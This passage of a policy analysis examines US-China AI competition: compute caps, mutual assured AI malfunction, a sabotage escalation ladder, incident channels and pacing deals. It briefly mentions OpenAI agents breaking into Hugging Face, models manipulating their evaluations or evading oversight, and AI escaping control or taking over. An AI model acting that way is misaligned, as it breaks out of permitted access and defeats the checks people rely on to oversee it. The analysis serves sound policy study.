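- **Older models for research.** Companies could automate AI research only with models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier.
- **A limit on risk.** Outside assessors would judge each company's risk, and the government would set a maximum.

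Lifland and colleagues consider the limit on risk ideal, but also the hardest to run well and the easiest for a bad government to abuse. Amodei's plan to block models whose safety has not kept up is close to such a limit. Lifland now prefers caps on compute, and doubts that anyone can assess risk well enough to avoid disputed judgements. An auditor can count hours of chip use more easily than estimate the chance of a catastrophe. But compute is a cruder target, and a cap would slow a careful lab as much as a careless one.

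### What the extra time would buy

Amodei hopes for an extra year or two. The table compares the proposals using the rate from Gan's model, in which a year of safety research cuts the danger to about 36% of what it would have been. The estimated delays refer to slightly different milestones, and Gan's rate is illustrative, so only the rough proportions matter.

| Step | Estimated delay | Danger that remains |
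|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay in pretraining | 2–3 days | 99% |
| 14-day wait for every new model | 37 days | 90% |
| 60-day wait for every new model | 126 days | 70% |
| 15% cap on capabilities compute | About a year | 36% |

These percentages include only the benefit of a later date. The 100 employees Anthropic moved could also make each month of safety work more productive, as could the roughly 150 product engineers it has been moving to security since April. Better security also protects the lead, and if the six weeks prevent one theft of model weights, they would be worth much more than three days.

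Lifland thinks even a year or two would be far too little. He thinks making the risk very small requires many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States was serious, and then try hard to negotiate. He would resume only if China was determined to race, and then as slowly as the United States could without losing. Larsen and Dean likewise expect their one-year delay would probably not prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to put something more durable in place. Amodei still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

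How much of its lead the United States would lose in a one-year delay depends on the numbers that started the dispute. Cutting capabilities research from 64% of a lab's compute to 15% would, by the square-root rule, roughly halve its speed. If copying supplies 47% of China's progress, a six-month lead would allow about 11 months of delay before China caught up, and a three-month lead fewer than six. After that, China would have little left to copy. An American lab limited to 15% would have about 82% as much compute for research as a Chinese lab still using 64% of its own, and would progress about 10% more slowly. On these assumptions, the United States could gain about a year without falling far behind, but only if its lead is closer to six months than three, and it would have little or no lead left at the end.

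## How the trailing country responds to a widening gap

A trailing country that sees the gap growing can cut off materials the leader needs, steal the leader's models, wreck its data centres or threaten war. Any of these could use up the time that the lead was supposed to provide. Most arguments for a wide lead assume instead that the trailing country will keep trying to catch up by ordinary means, or will give up and accept terms.

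### The security dilemma

A security dilemma arises when the steps one country takes to protect itself make another country feel less safe. The second country then takes precautions that alarm the first, and both can end up worse off even if neither wanted a fight. Export controls can create this dilemma. An American official may support them because a lead would allow time for safety work. In Beijing's view, the same controls keep the best chips out of Chinese hospitals and factories as well as the army, and some supporters of the controls openly want military superiority.

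The dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending, and when preparations for the two look alike. AI makes the second problem severe. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe write that civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, so a country could check a rival's military AI only by looking into that rival's military and economic secrets. Their essay appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania.

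Whether AI favours attackers is less clear. James Fearon, another contributor, guesses that it will help defenders on the battlefield, because better targeting does most harm to the side that has to cross open ground. He sees a possible exception in an AI that could remove every intruder from its own side's networks while disabling the enemy's command systems. Chinese military planners have some reason to take that exception seriously, because OpenAI announced in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cyber capability.

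By May 2025, China had retaliated against American controls by banning some exports of critical minerals and rare earths. The Cairo Review predicted that the cost to Western carmakers and other firms would grow. It also warned that because American labs rely on chips made in Taiwan, Beijing might act against the island if it believed those labs were close to AGI, even if it otherwise would not have.

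### Superintelligence Strategy

The best-known account of how a rival might fight back is *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). It argues that a country with sole control of superintelligence could develop new weapons faster than anyone could respond, and might find a way around nuclear deterrence. Its rivals could not rely on its promises to behave well, and they would also be in danger if it lost control of the AI. Their survival would be at stake in both cases, so they would try to stop the project before it succeeded.

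*Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper published in March 2025, criticises what it calls the monopoly strategy, in which one country builds superintelligence first and uses it to dominate the rest. One example is the Manhattan Project for AI that a congressional commission had recommended four months earlier. The paper argues that this strategy wrongly assumes rivals would accept lasting inferiority, or the risk of human extinction, when they could act to prevent both.

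They expect a rival to escalate roughly as follows:

1. **Espionage.** Spies find out how far the project has got.
2. **Covert sabotage.** Insiders or hackers quietly spoil a training run, so that the model turns out worse than it should.
3. **Open cyberattacks.** Hackers disable a data centre's cooling or the power plants that supply it.
4. **Physical strikes.** Missiles or other weapons destroy data centres.
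5. **Wider hostilities.** The rival threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

A leader that expected all this would not try for a monopoly. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. They think it will arise by default but could easily become unstable. To keep it stable, they recommend that governments make clear what would provoke them, build data centres far from cities, and let each other verify what those data centres are doing.

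MAIM also requires AI projects to stay vulnerable, which conflicts with the case for using a lead to slow down. A leader that protects its models from theft has more room to do so, because its rival can copy less. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if AI projects became very hard to hack or sabotage, only the threat of missile attacks would be left, which they call dangerously unstable. Better security could therefore make a lead last longer but also make an attack on the leader more violent.

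On this account, a rival cares more about the gap in capability than about how advanced the leader's AI is. The length of tasks AI can handle now doubles every four months, so a leader three months ahead can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as its rival can. If automated research cut the doubling time to one month, the same lead would let it handle tasks eight times as long. A rival that tolerates a three-month lead today might not tolerate it then.

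### Red lines and visibility

A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually. Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that the United States could approach superintelligence in steps so small that none would seem worth starting a war over.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that a usable red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research with full autonomy rather than assisting human researchers as they did in 2025. David Abecassis, who helped draft MIRI's treaty, objects that a recursion might take only days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most projections it takes months or years.

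The line between AI assistance and recursive self-improvement has since become harder to see. By September 2026, AI agents were putting in more working time than people at OpenAI's research organisation, but people still set the priorities and often had to step in. A foreign intelligence service would have to judge how rare those interventions must become before the work counts as recursive self-improvement.

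A vague threat can still deter. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO countries. It is unclear exactly what a Russian jet would have to do for NATO to shoot it down, but Russia is probably more careful than it would be if it knew NATO would never fire. A vague threat works less well, though, if the country making it cannot see what its rival is doing.

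AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes two ways a government could misjudge a rival's AI progress. American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and conclude that China was about to build superintelligence. Or they might miss a new algorithm that needs few chips, much as DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior American officials in January 2025. If each government also fears that the other will strike on bad information, each has a reason to strike first.

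A foreign government would usually know less about what a lab's AI systems are doing than the lab itself, and even the lab can be slow to notice, as OpenAI was during the Hugging Face incident.

### Would sabotage work?

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025) that the threat of sabotage gives a country little reason to halt its AI programme, because it would lose roughly as much by halting as it would if a rival sabotaged the programme. Hendrycks and Khoja quote this objection.

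The objection holds when trying is worthwhile despite the risk of sabotage. Let *V* be the value of succeeding, *C* the cost of trying, *q* the chance that sabotage stops the project, and *D* any damage the sabotage does beyond the project. Trying is worthwhile if (1 − *q*)*V* is greater than *C* + *qD*. Suppose, for illustration, that *V* is 10, *C* is 1 and sabotage works 80% of the time. The country should then go ahead unless *D* is above 1.25, so an 80% chance of losing the project is not enough to deter it without further damage.

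Hendrycks and Khoja reply, in effect, that *C* is large. A country determined to build superintelligence would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, which would slow its research. Refusing to negotiate would also reveal its intentions and justify stronger measures. They think these effects would make the threat of sabotage useful even if it did not stop the project.

Critics also doubt that a rival could do enough damage. Wildeford and Delaney note that a company can rebuild a data centre or move its training elsewhere. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja, by contrast, stress that frontier AI is exposed because it depends on a fragile supply chain and on data centres so large and hot that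 companies cannot easily put them underground.

Both sides may be right about different levels of escalation. Ruining one training run is much easier than stopping a country's AI industry for years. But the country could start another run within weeks or months, so a rival that wanted a long delay would have to keep attacking or escalate.

Escalation could involve the use of nuclear weapons. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Wildeford and Delaney therefore think Chinese leaders might risk American domination rather than nuclear war. If American officials expected them to make that choice, they would not take China's threat of sabotage seriously.

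### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that helped nuclear deterrence work and compare them with MAIM.

| Condition | Nuclear weapons | Sabotage of AI projects |
|---|---|---|
| Clear red line | A nuclear attack | No agreed level of AI progress |
| Visible threat | Missiles can be seen coming | A country may be able to hide its project |
| Known attacker | Usually obvious | AI could imitate another country's methods |
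| Ability to hit back survives | Very likely | Unclear |
| Response succeeds | Very likely | Unclear |
| Weapon stays under control | Very likely | The AI itself may escape control |
| Both sides understand the logic | Yes | Not yet |

Hendrycks and Khoja think several of these conditions are irrelevant to MAIM. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM relies on the threat of stopping a project before it succeeds. MAIM therefore does not require an arsenal that can survive an attack, and sabotage can deter even if nobody knows who did it. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme. That comparison is closer in some ways than nuclear deterrence, but Iran could not respond with nuclear weapons, as the United States and China could.

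Mazarr sees this difference as the main problem. Nuclear deterrence worked because neither side could gain by striking first, while MAIM relies on both sides being ready to strike first. Mazarr, Rehman and Mueller had warned that MAIM could produce "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that bad intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, and that their proposals would reduce the danger.

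Some critics also doubt that superintelligence could overcome nuclear deterrence, as Hendrycks and colleagues fear it might. Wildeford and Delaney think a rival could probably protect its nuclear forces well enough to keep them usable, and Mazarr sees little danger of weapons that would disarm other countries. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues in more detail that even a very advanced AI could not reliably destroy all of a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons, because nobody could test such an attack and the defender could use decoys or isolate its systems from outside networks. A country with nuclear weapons could therefore resist coercion on anything it considered vital, however far behind it was in AI.

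If Fearon is right, China has less reason to attack because of a wide gap, but the United States also gains less from having one. Amodei's original entente strategy relied partly on military superiority to pressure rivals into an agreement, and nuclear weapons would remove much of that pressure.

Karl Mueller, writing in the same collection, adds that leaders act on what they believe AI can do, even if they are wrong. A Chinese government that wrongly expected an American AI to disable its nuclear weapons might still attack.

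Mazarr would rather lower the stakes. The United States and China would pledge not to attack each other's AI projects and would watch each other closely. Both would keep investing so that neither fell far behind, and both would protect their societies against AI-enabled attacks and accidents. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise proposes deterring conflict by making the AI industry harder to disrupt. Mazarr's plan aims to keep the United States from falling badly behind, which requires a much smaller lead than the 12 to 24 months Anthropic hopes for.

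### How likely is an attack?

Delaney divides the argument for MAIM into three steps. Delaney estimates about a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, Delaney gives about a 60% chance that China would take action that set American AI back by at least six months, and if that happened, about a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplied together, these estimates give roughly a 25% chance that MAIM works as described.

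Delaney's figures also imply a 42% chance of serious Chinese sabotage and a 17% chance that the United States would refuse to back down after it. The 17% figure is the most worrying because it covers the cases most likely to lead to a major war. All three inputs are one person's judgement, but a strategy that relies on a wide lead has to allow for this outcome even if the true chance is much lower.

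A wide American lead over China could also provoke other countries that feel threatened by it, even those that rarely appear in comparisons of the best models. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to use sabotage, because it cannot otherwise compete in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country in Russia's position might even prefer war if it lost hope of stealing the best models or disrupting them.

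### What China's leaders are aiming for

How much China would risk to prevent an American monopoly depends on what its leaders want from AI. Chan thinks they want wide adoption more than AGI, and cites official programmes as evidence. The 2017 national AI plan and the more recent "AI Plus" initiative aim to bring AI into industry, science and public services. China's latest five-year plan prioritises robots and other physical uses of AI, which are also a key target for a new $138 billion state venture fund. The five-year plan uses the phrase "extraordinary measures" only for technologies that the United States restricts, especially semiconductors.

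Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026.

DeepSeek and Alibaba, however, talk about building AGI, and AI Frontiers notes that leading Chinese labs describe their ambitions in terms of the national goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. Chan acknowledges that Chinese military and security agencies have long wanted AI for both offense and defense. A country can also develop very powerful AI without making it an official goal if its companies keep improving their models.

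China may emphasize AI adoption partly out of necessity. Chan attributes the emphasis to policy priorities and to shortages of chips and capital. If the shortages matter more, China might race much harder with plenty of chips, and its present restraint would be weak evidence of what its leaders want.

Several specialists doubt that Beijing sees an American lead as an emergency. According to Mazarr, most reports on official Chinese thinking indicate that Chinese experts see a gradual contest in which no moment of strategic defeat is approaching. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, then steal what it can and put the technology to better use. An attack would interrupt the American research that this strategy depends on. Delaney adds that influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's language models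 can lead to superintelligence.

But these attitudes come from a period in which Chinese labs have stayed within months of the frontier. A government can easily be relaxed about a gap it expects to close, so they are weak evidence of how the Chinese government would react to falling two years behind and losing access to both American chips and American models.

### How Beijing read the calls to slow down

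China's reaction to Amodei's September essay illustrates the security dilemma. Amodei asked companies to slow down for safety, and wrote that slowing down worldwide would require cooperation with China. He also asked Washington to keep powerful chips and chipmaking machines from China, and to act against smuggling and Chinese use of foreign data centres. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry also criticised the essay.

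On September 14, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun responded to a question about the essay by saying that all parties should work together on AI and that "vicious competition" would disrupt global governance. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) also reports that the head of the Ministry of State Security had recently called for a system to prevent and manage AI security risks. So at least one powerful Chinese official was asking for more attention to safety while the government rejected Amodei's terms.

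Chinese state media were blunter. In the *Global Times*, Qi quotes experts who see no real difference between American companies that want to slow down and American politicians who refuse to, since in their view both want to contain China and preserve American dominance. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, describes the calls to slow down as an attempt to stop competitors from narrowing the gap, and predicts that no company will actually slow down. Li Yong, of the China Association of International Trade, calls the proposals a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments have not yet given them an overwhelming lead.

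In the same newspaper, Chen quotes Xin Qiang of Fudan University, who makes a more careful version of the argument. Xin wants common rules and worries that politicians are neglecting safety, but objects to any system of AI governance that locks in existing advantages.

A state newspaper chooses experts who suit its message, and most of those it quoted work on trade or telecommunications, not AI safety. Their comments show what the Chinese government is willing to let people read, which may differ from what its leaders think. Still, part of their interpretation is based on what Amodei said. He wanted democracies to slow down only as far as they could while keeping their lead over China, so a Chinese reader could reasonably conclude that the plan would keep China behind.

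Ma's prediction was too strong, since Anthropic did delay a pretraining run in November. But that delay gains so little time that it probably won't persuade anyone in Beijing that American labs are giving up much.

### Is a close race more dangerous?

Supporters of a wide lead can reply that a close race is dangerous too. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, argues in the RAND and Pennsylvania collection that fierce competition makes companies and countries cut corners on safety and security. Brundage thinks companies already do this, and expects the consequences to get worse as AI improves. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, the leader also takes fewer precautions when a rival is close.

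A wide lead might also prevent misunderstandings. In the same collection, Sarah Kreps argues that the period before AGI is the most dangerous, when governments are unsure what their rivals can do, and concludes that a faster and more open race could be safer than a slow and secretive one. By the same reasoning, two governments have less to misjudge if both know which is far ahead. But the leader would have to let others see what it had built, and American labs keep some of their strongest models private.

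Mueller, however, thinks a preventive attack is most likely when one country seems about to win and become far more powerful. The leader could also attack, if it had built AGI and wanted to keep its rivals from getting it.

A wider lead may reduce the risk of accidents but increase the risk of war. The race model gives a rough way to compare the two. If full precautions take ten months and the rivals are bitter enemies, each extra month of lead reduces the risk of disaster by 10 percentage points. If that month also raised the risk of an equally disastrous war by more than 10 points, the leader would be worse off. Extending the lead beyond ten months would not make the leader any more careful, but it could still frighten the rival.

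The ten-month figure is invented, and safety work may take much longer. If it takes years, widening the lead to 24 months would still make the leader more careful, which strengthens the case for a wide gap. A leader that visibly slows down and lets the gap shrink probably gives its rival less reason to attack than one that uses its lead to pull further ahead.

### What to watch for

If China will not accept a wide gap, its behaviour should change as the gap grows. Its officials might start describing specific kinds of American AI research as threats to the country's survival. The government might pool its companies' chips in a single secret project. Hackers who have so far mostly stolen information might start damaging training runs or cooling systems. Tougher trade retaliation after each new American restriction would be weaker evidence, since governments also retaliate over ordinary commercial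 disputes.

If China can live with a gap, it will probably keep putting its money into robots and AI adoption even when it can get more chips. The American licences for H200 chips could test this. If Chinese companies use the chips mainly to serve customers, they are probably doing what they wanted to do anyway. If they put the chips straight into much larger training runs, chip scarcity probably explains more of China's restraint than Chan suggests. The clearest sign of Beijing's own view would be whether it paid for those runs.

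If a close race causes carelessness, labs will test their models for longer when their lead grows and cut testing short when a rival gets close. OpenAI shelved a model in September and Anthropic delayed one in November, both with Chinese labs only months behind, so a close race does not rule out caution. Neither company gave up much time, however, and both may have been thinking more about each other than about China. A clearer sign that close races cause carelessness would be a lab that had planned to hold back a model but released it because a Chinese competitor had just caught up.

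## Whether an agreement is within reach, and whether a lead helps to get one

The United States and China have not agreed to slow AI development, and President Trump has said he does not want to. In 2026 the two governments did agree to hold regular talks on AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. Some writers think the United States could use its advantages to turn those talks into a deal on the pace of AI development. Others doubt that a country far ahead would sign one, and the early history of the atomic bomb partly supports their view.

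### What Trump and Xi have agreed

Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November. In Beijing in May, they agreed to start government talks on AI, the first of Trump's presidency, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). A 2026 article from Fudan University in Shanghai called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising. The specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were less sure what the new channels would achieve.

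In Washington in September, the U.S. and Chinese governments set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that some people compare the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", but that nobody has explained which incidents would be serious enough to justify using it. By mid-November the governments still had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

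Even so, such a channel could prevent a dangerous mistake. If the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had broken into a Chinese company instead, officials in Beijing might have mistaken the accident for an American attack. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that analysts valued the new working groups because they could stop disputes from escalating.

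The U.S. and Chinese governments do not always describe their agreements in the same way. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts. The White House said both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers, but the Chinese text calls it AI.

The American and Chinese accounts of the third meeting, in Shenzhen on November 19, differed on a more important point. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that people should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The Chinese state news agency's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for AI to remain under human control but does not mention a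 military agreement. If Bessent is right, the two countries have gone beyond Xi's November 2024 agreement with President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons (China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026)).

None of this limits how fast either country develops AI. Bessent expected the dialogue to cover methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), but *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) reports no commitment to slow down. Trump told NBC after the Shenzhen meeting that he and Xi favoured "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant (BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026)). He also said he would not allow strong regulation.

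Xi sounds more worried about AI than Trump does (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)), but a country can insist on human control and still develop AI as fast as it can. Before the September summit, Trump said that China shared his wish to leave AI as it was (Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026)). He may have misrepresented China's position, but Beijing has not publicly offered to slow down.

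### What specialists expect

The Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), published ten days before the September summit, also advised readers in the rest of its headline not to count the two leaders out. So far, the advice not to count on them has held up better.

The Center for American Progress, a think tank in Washington, argued before the September talks that important groups might not take up pacing until one of the two governments treated it as a priority, or at least a possibility. Neither government has signaled that it does. The think tank also thought self-interest on both sides would be enough, without trust.

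In the Brookings podcast *Can we slow down AI without losing to China?* (2026), Elham Tabassi and Kyle Chan discussed whether fears of catastrophe are overshadowing more immediate threats. The answer affects what kind of agreement a government should want. An incident channel and shared testing methods would help with cyberattacks and accidents, but a government that expects AI to escape human control within a few years would want limits on development.

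Trade could also upset the talks. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) think that new American chip restrictions, an unfinished tariff deal and changing politics in Washington will test relations. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, when they may settle the tariffs.

### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which dates from the same month as the Washington summit, is a set of voluntary promises by American companies. China has no part in it. The companies made no commitment to Beijing, and Chinese labs promised nothing in return.

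The accord could still make a later agreement easier. The US government cannot credibly promise China that American labs will slow down unless it knows what those labs are doing, and the accord's audits would help it find out. But the accord doesn't limit how fast the labs can move, so the auditors would have no such limit to check. The government would need a further agreement with the companies, or a law, before it could offer China one.

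### A deal that China could sign

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that China will not agree to a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be prepared to threaten "throttling" to encourage a mutual deal, a strategy they sum up as "trade throttling for pacing".

Their premise rules out even equal limits on both countries. If both halved their speed, neither would gain on the other, so China would stay in second place for as long as the limits lasted.

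Under a common ceiling on AI ability, by contrast, American labs would stop at the ceiling and Chinese labs could keep going until they caught up. A deal that satisfies Goldstein and Salib's premise probably needs such a ceiling, or a slower pace for the United States than for China.

A threat matters because China might prefer to keep racing even if offered fair terms. To be useful, the threatened action has to hurt China, and China has to believe that the United States would take it and would stop if China signed. The United States could threaten China's access to chips or its wider trade, but neither threat clearly meets all these conditions.

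Chip restrictions probably hurt Chinese AI development and may explain some of this autumn's delays to Chinese models. The Commerce Department tightened chip access again on November 16, three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Xi still met Trump and asked for cooperation on AI security, so the tougher controls did not end the talks, but they did not produce an offer to slow down either.

The threat may also weaken with time, because China is preparing to do without American chips. AsiaOne reports that Bessent said China has ordered few of the H200 chips it is allowed to buy because it is trying to develop its own, though he thinks it is probably many years behind.

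The United States may find it harder to promise relief from its chip export controls. If Congress passes the proposed ban on selling Blackwell-class chips to China, Trump could not offer those chips in return for China signing an agreement while the ban lasted. Many supporters of a wide lead would like to keep the controls whatever China does, which may slow China down but would give it no reason to sign.

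Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) describes a similar choice for the United States, between treating its technology controls as something to trade with China and enforcing them firmly. Rhodium thinks a middle path is more likely. That could be the worst outcome for Goldstein and Salib's plan, which needs both controls strict enough to hurt China and a government willing to relax them.

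Threatening wider trade has different problems. China has become less dependent on the American market since its first trade deal with Trump, and has shown that it will withhold critical minerals and magnets, according to ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans*. The two governments are also negotiating tariff cuts on about $30 billion of imports on each side, and BigGo Finance reports that Trump asked Xi to buy more from American farmers. Chinese officials could reasonably doubt that Trump would risk the tariff cuts and farm sales for an AI slowdown he does not want.

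China can also misread American pressure. Asia Times (2026) reports that when news of the September talks broke in July, Chinese state media and commentators claimed Washington had asked for the talks because it feared losing the AI race. They expected tighter controls, which they thought would only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency. If the Chinese government believes this too, it will wait for the pressure to fail.

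### Agreeing on when to brake

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, starts from the dangers the two countries share. Shlomit Wagman used to lead Israel's anti-money-laundering authority and has chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards in that field. Wagman does not expect the U.S. and China to agree soon on privacy, censorship or military uses of AI. But neither would gain from losing control of a system that can copy itself, evade oversight or help someone cause a biological catastrophe.

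So they should agree on early warning signs, and on which kinds of development would slow or pause when those signs appeared. The pause should come before a model has the dangerous ability, because by then it may be too late. Wagman's examples include:

- AI systems doing a rapidly growing share of AI research by themselves
- models trying to manipulate their evaluations in more sophisticated ways
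- sharp progress towards dangerous biological or cyber abilities
- unusual increases in computing power
- methods that make it much harder for people to see what AI systems are doing.

Wagman thinks this is more realistic than negotiating a permanent speed limit. No one can check compliance perfectly, so the pact would need to make detection likely enough, and the penalty large enough, that countries do better by complying. If a country would gain *G* by cheating undetected and lose *P* if caught, and the chance of being caught is *q*, it does better by complying when *P* is more than *G*(1 − *q*)/*q*. The penalty has to exceed a quarter of the gain if the chance of being caught is 80%, and four times the gain if the chance is 20%.

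That would be a very large penalty if the gain were sole possession of superintelligence. It is also unclear who could impose it. The United States and China can each hurt the other's economy, but each would also suffer from doing so.

Another difficulty is that some of the warning signs have already appeared, including the Hugging Face attack and the amount of research that AI agents now do at OpenAI. If the two governments set the thresholds below today's levels, American labs would have to slow down as soon as the pact began. The governments would then be negotiating about speed, which Wagman hoped to avoid. Higher thresholds would be easier to accept but would leave less time before the danger arrived.

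The pact has an important advantage, though, which is that safety work could continue after China caught up. Suppose the pact requires a pause at a certain level of ability until safeguards improve. The United States reaches that level first and waits, and when Chinese labs reach it, they have to wait too. An American government that wanted its lead only to make time for safety work would lose nothing it valued. If the United States slowed down alone, its time for that work would run out when China caught up.

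A government that wanted military superiority would see the same pact as a bad bargain, and a worse one the wider its lead. It would be more willing to give up a three-month lead than the 24-month lead that Anthropic hopes for.

### What a lead does to the bargaining

A wide lead might give the United States the leverage that Anthropic expects. But it might also make an agreement harder to reach, because a country far ahead may see no reason to sign, and its rival may see no reason to accept terms that keep it behind. A small model shows how a lead could have both effects.

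Suppose a race has a 40% chance of ending in a catastrophe that leaves everyone with nothing, and a deal would reduce this to 10%. Without a catastrophe, the winner of a race takes all the benefits, worth 1, while a deal divides them in agreed shares. If the leader's chance of winning is *p*, racing is worth 0.6*p* to it on average, and a deal that gives it a share *s* is worth 0.9*s*. The leader should therefore accept any share of at least 2*p*/3. By the same reasoning, the follower should accept any share of at least 2(1 − *p*)/3.

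| Leader's chance of winning | Smallest share the leader accepts | Smallest share the follower accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 33% |
| 70% | 47% | 20% |
| 90% | 60% | 7% |

The two minimum shares always add up to two-thirds, so there is always a division that both sides should prefer to racing. A bigger lead gives the leader a larger share, which is the leverage Anthropic describes. But a leader with more than a 75% chance of winning refuses an equal split. If the follower will accept nothing less than an equal split, as Goldstein and Salib's premise suggests, a lead that large makes a deal impossible.

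The percentages are invented, but changing them shows how a government's beliefs affect its willingness to sign. If the leader's government believes that a deal would make nobody safer, it wants a share at least as large as its chance of winning, so it refuses an equal split as soon as it is ahead. A wider lead then gives it another reason not to sign. The Trump administration's position is close to this, since Bessent calls the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

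Throttling leaves the follower worse off if it refuses an agreement, so it helps when the follower is the one refusing. It does not lower the share the leader demands. As of December 2026, neither government is offering to slow down, so pressure on China would address only China's side of the problem.

The model also assumes that both countries will keep their promises. A follower that signs away its chance of catching up has to trust a stronger rival to go on sharing the benefits, as the Soviet Union was asked to do in 1946.

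### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from July 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. In June 1946, the United States proposed that the world give up the bomb.

Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, presented the plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. An international authority would own or control the dangerous parts of the atomic industry, beginning with uranium, and inspect the rest. Countries that broke the rules would face punishment, which no member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once the controls were working.

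Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then work out the controls. The Soviet Union also insisted on keeping its veto. At the end of the year the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but Soviet opposition kept it from taking effect.

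Each country asked the other to take the first risk. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to inspectors and give up its bomb project while the United States still had bombs. Even after the Americans had disposed of them, only they would have known from experience how to build more. That looks much like a deal that keeps the trailing country in second place. Under Gromyko's plan, the Americans would have given up their advantage before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was doing.

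The monopoly did not persuade Stalin to accept. He had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, and the first Soviet bomb closely copied an American design that spies had supplied. American officials misjudged how long their lead would last. In July 1949, a month before the Soviet test, the Central Intelligence Agency considered mid-1953 the most probable date for a Soviet bomb.

The United States also did not slow its own work on nuclear weapons while it negotiated. It tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll in July 1946, weeks after Baruch's speech.

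This supports the critics of leverage, but it is only one case. Stalin might have refused any plan that allowed foreign inspectors into the Soviet Union, even if he had already had the bomb. The United States also never tried an ultimatum, though the philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested in the late 1940s that the West should threaten war to make the Soviet Union accept international control. The failure of Baruch's plan therefore does not show whether such a threat, or a milder one like throttling, would have worked.

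The main nuclear agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union came after the American nuclear monopoly had ended. The two countries signed a partial ban on nuclear tests in 1963, a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1968, and limits on their own missiles in 1972. In 1963 the United States still had several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union, so being ahead did not prevent agreement, but by then either country could do terrible damage to the other. Atoms for Peace, which Amodei cites as a model for his entente strategy, also began after the monopoly, in December 1953, and it did not lead the Soviet Union to stop competing.

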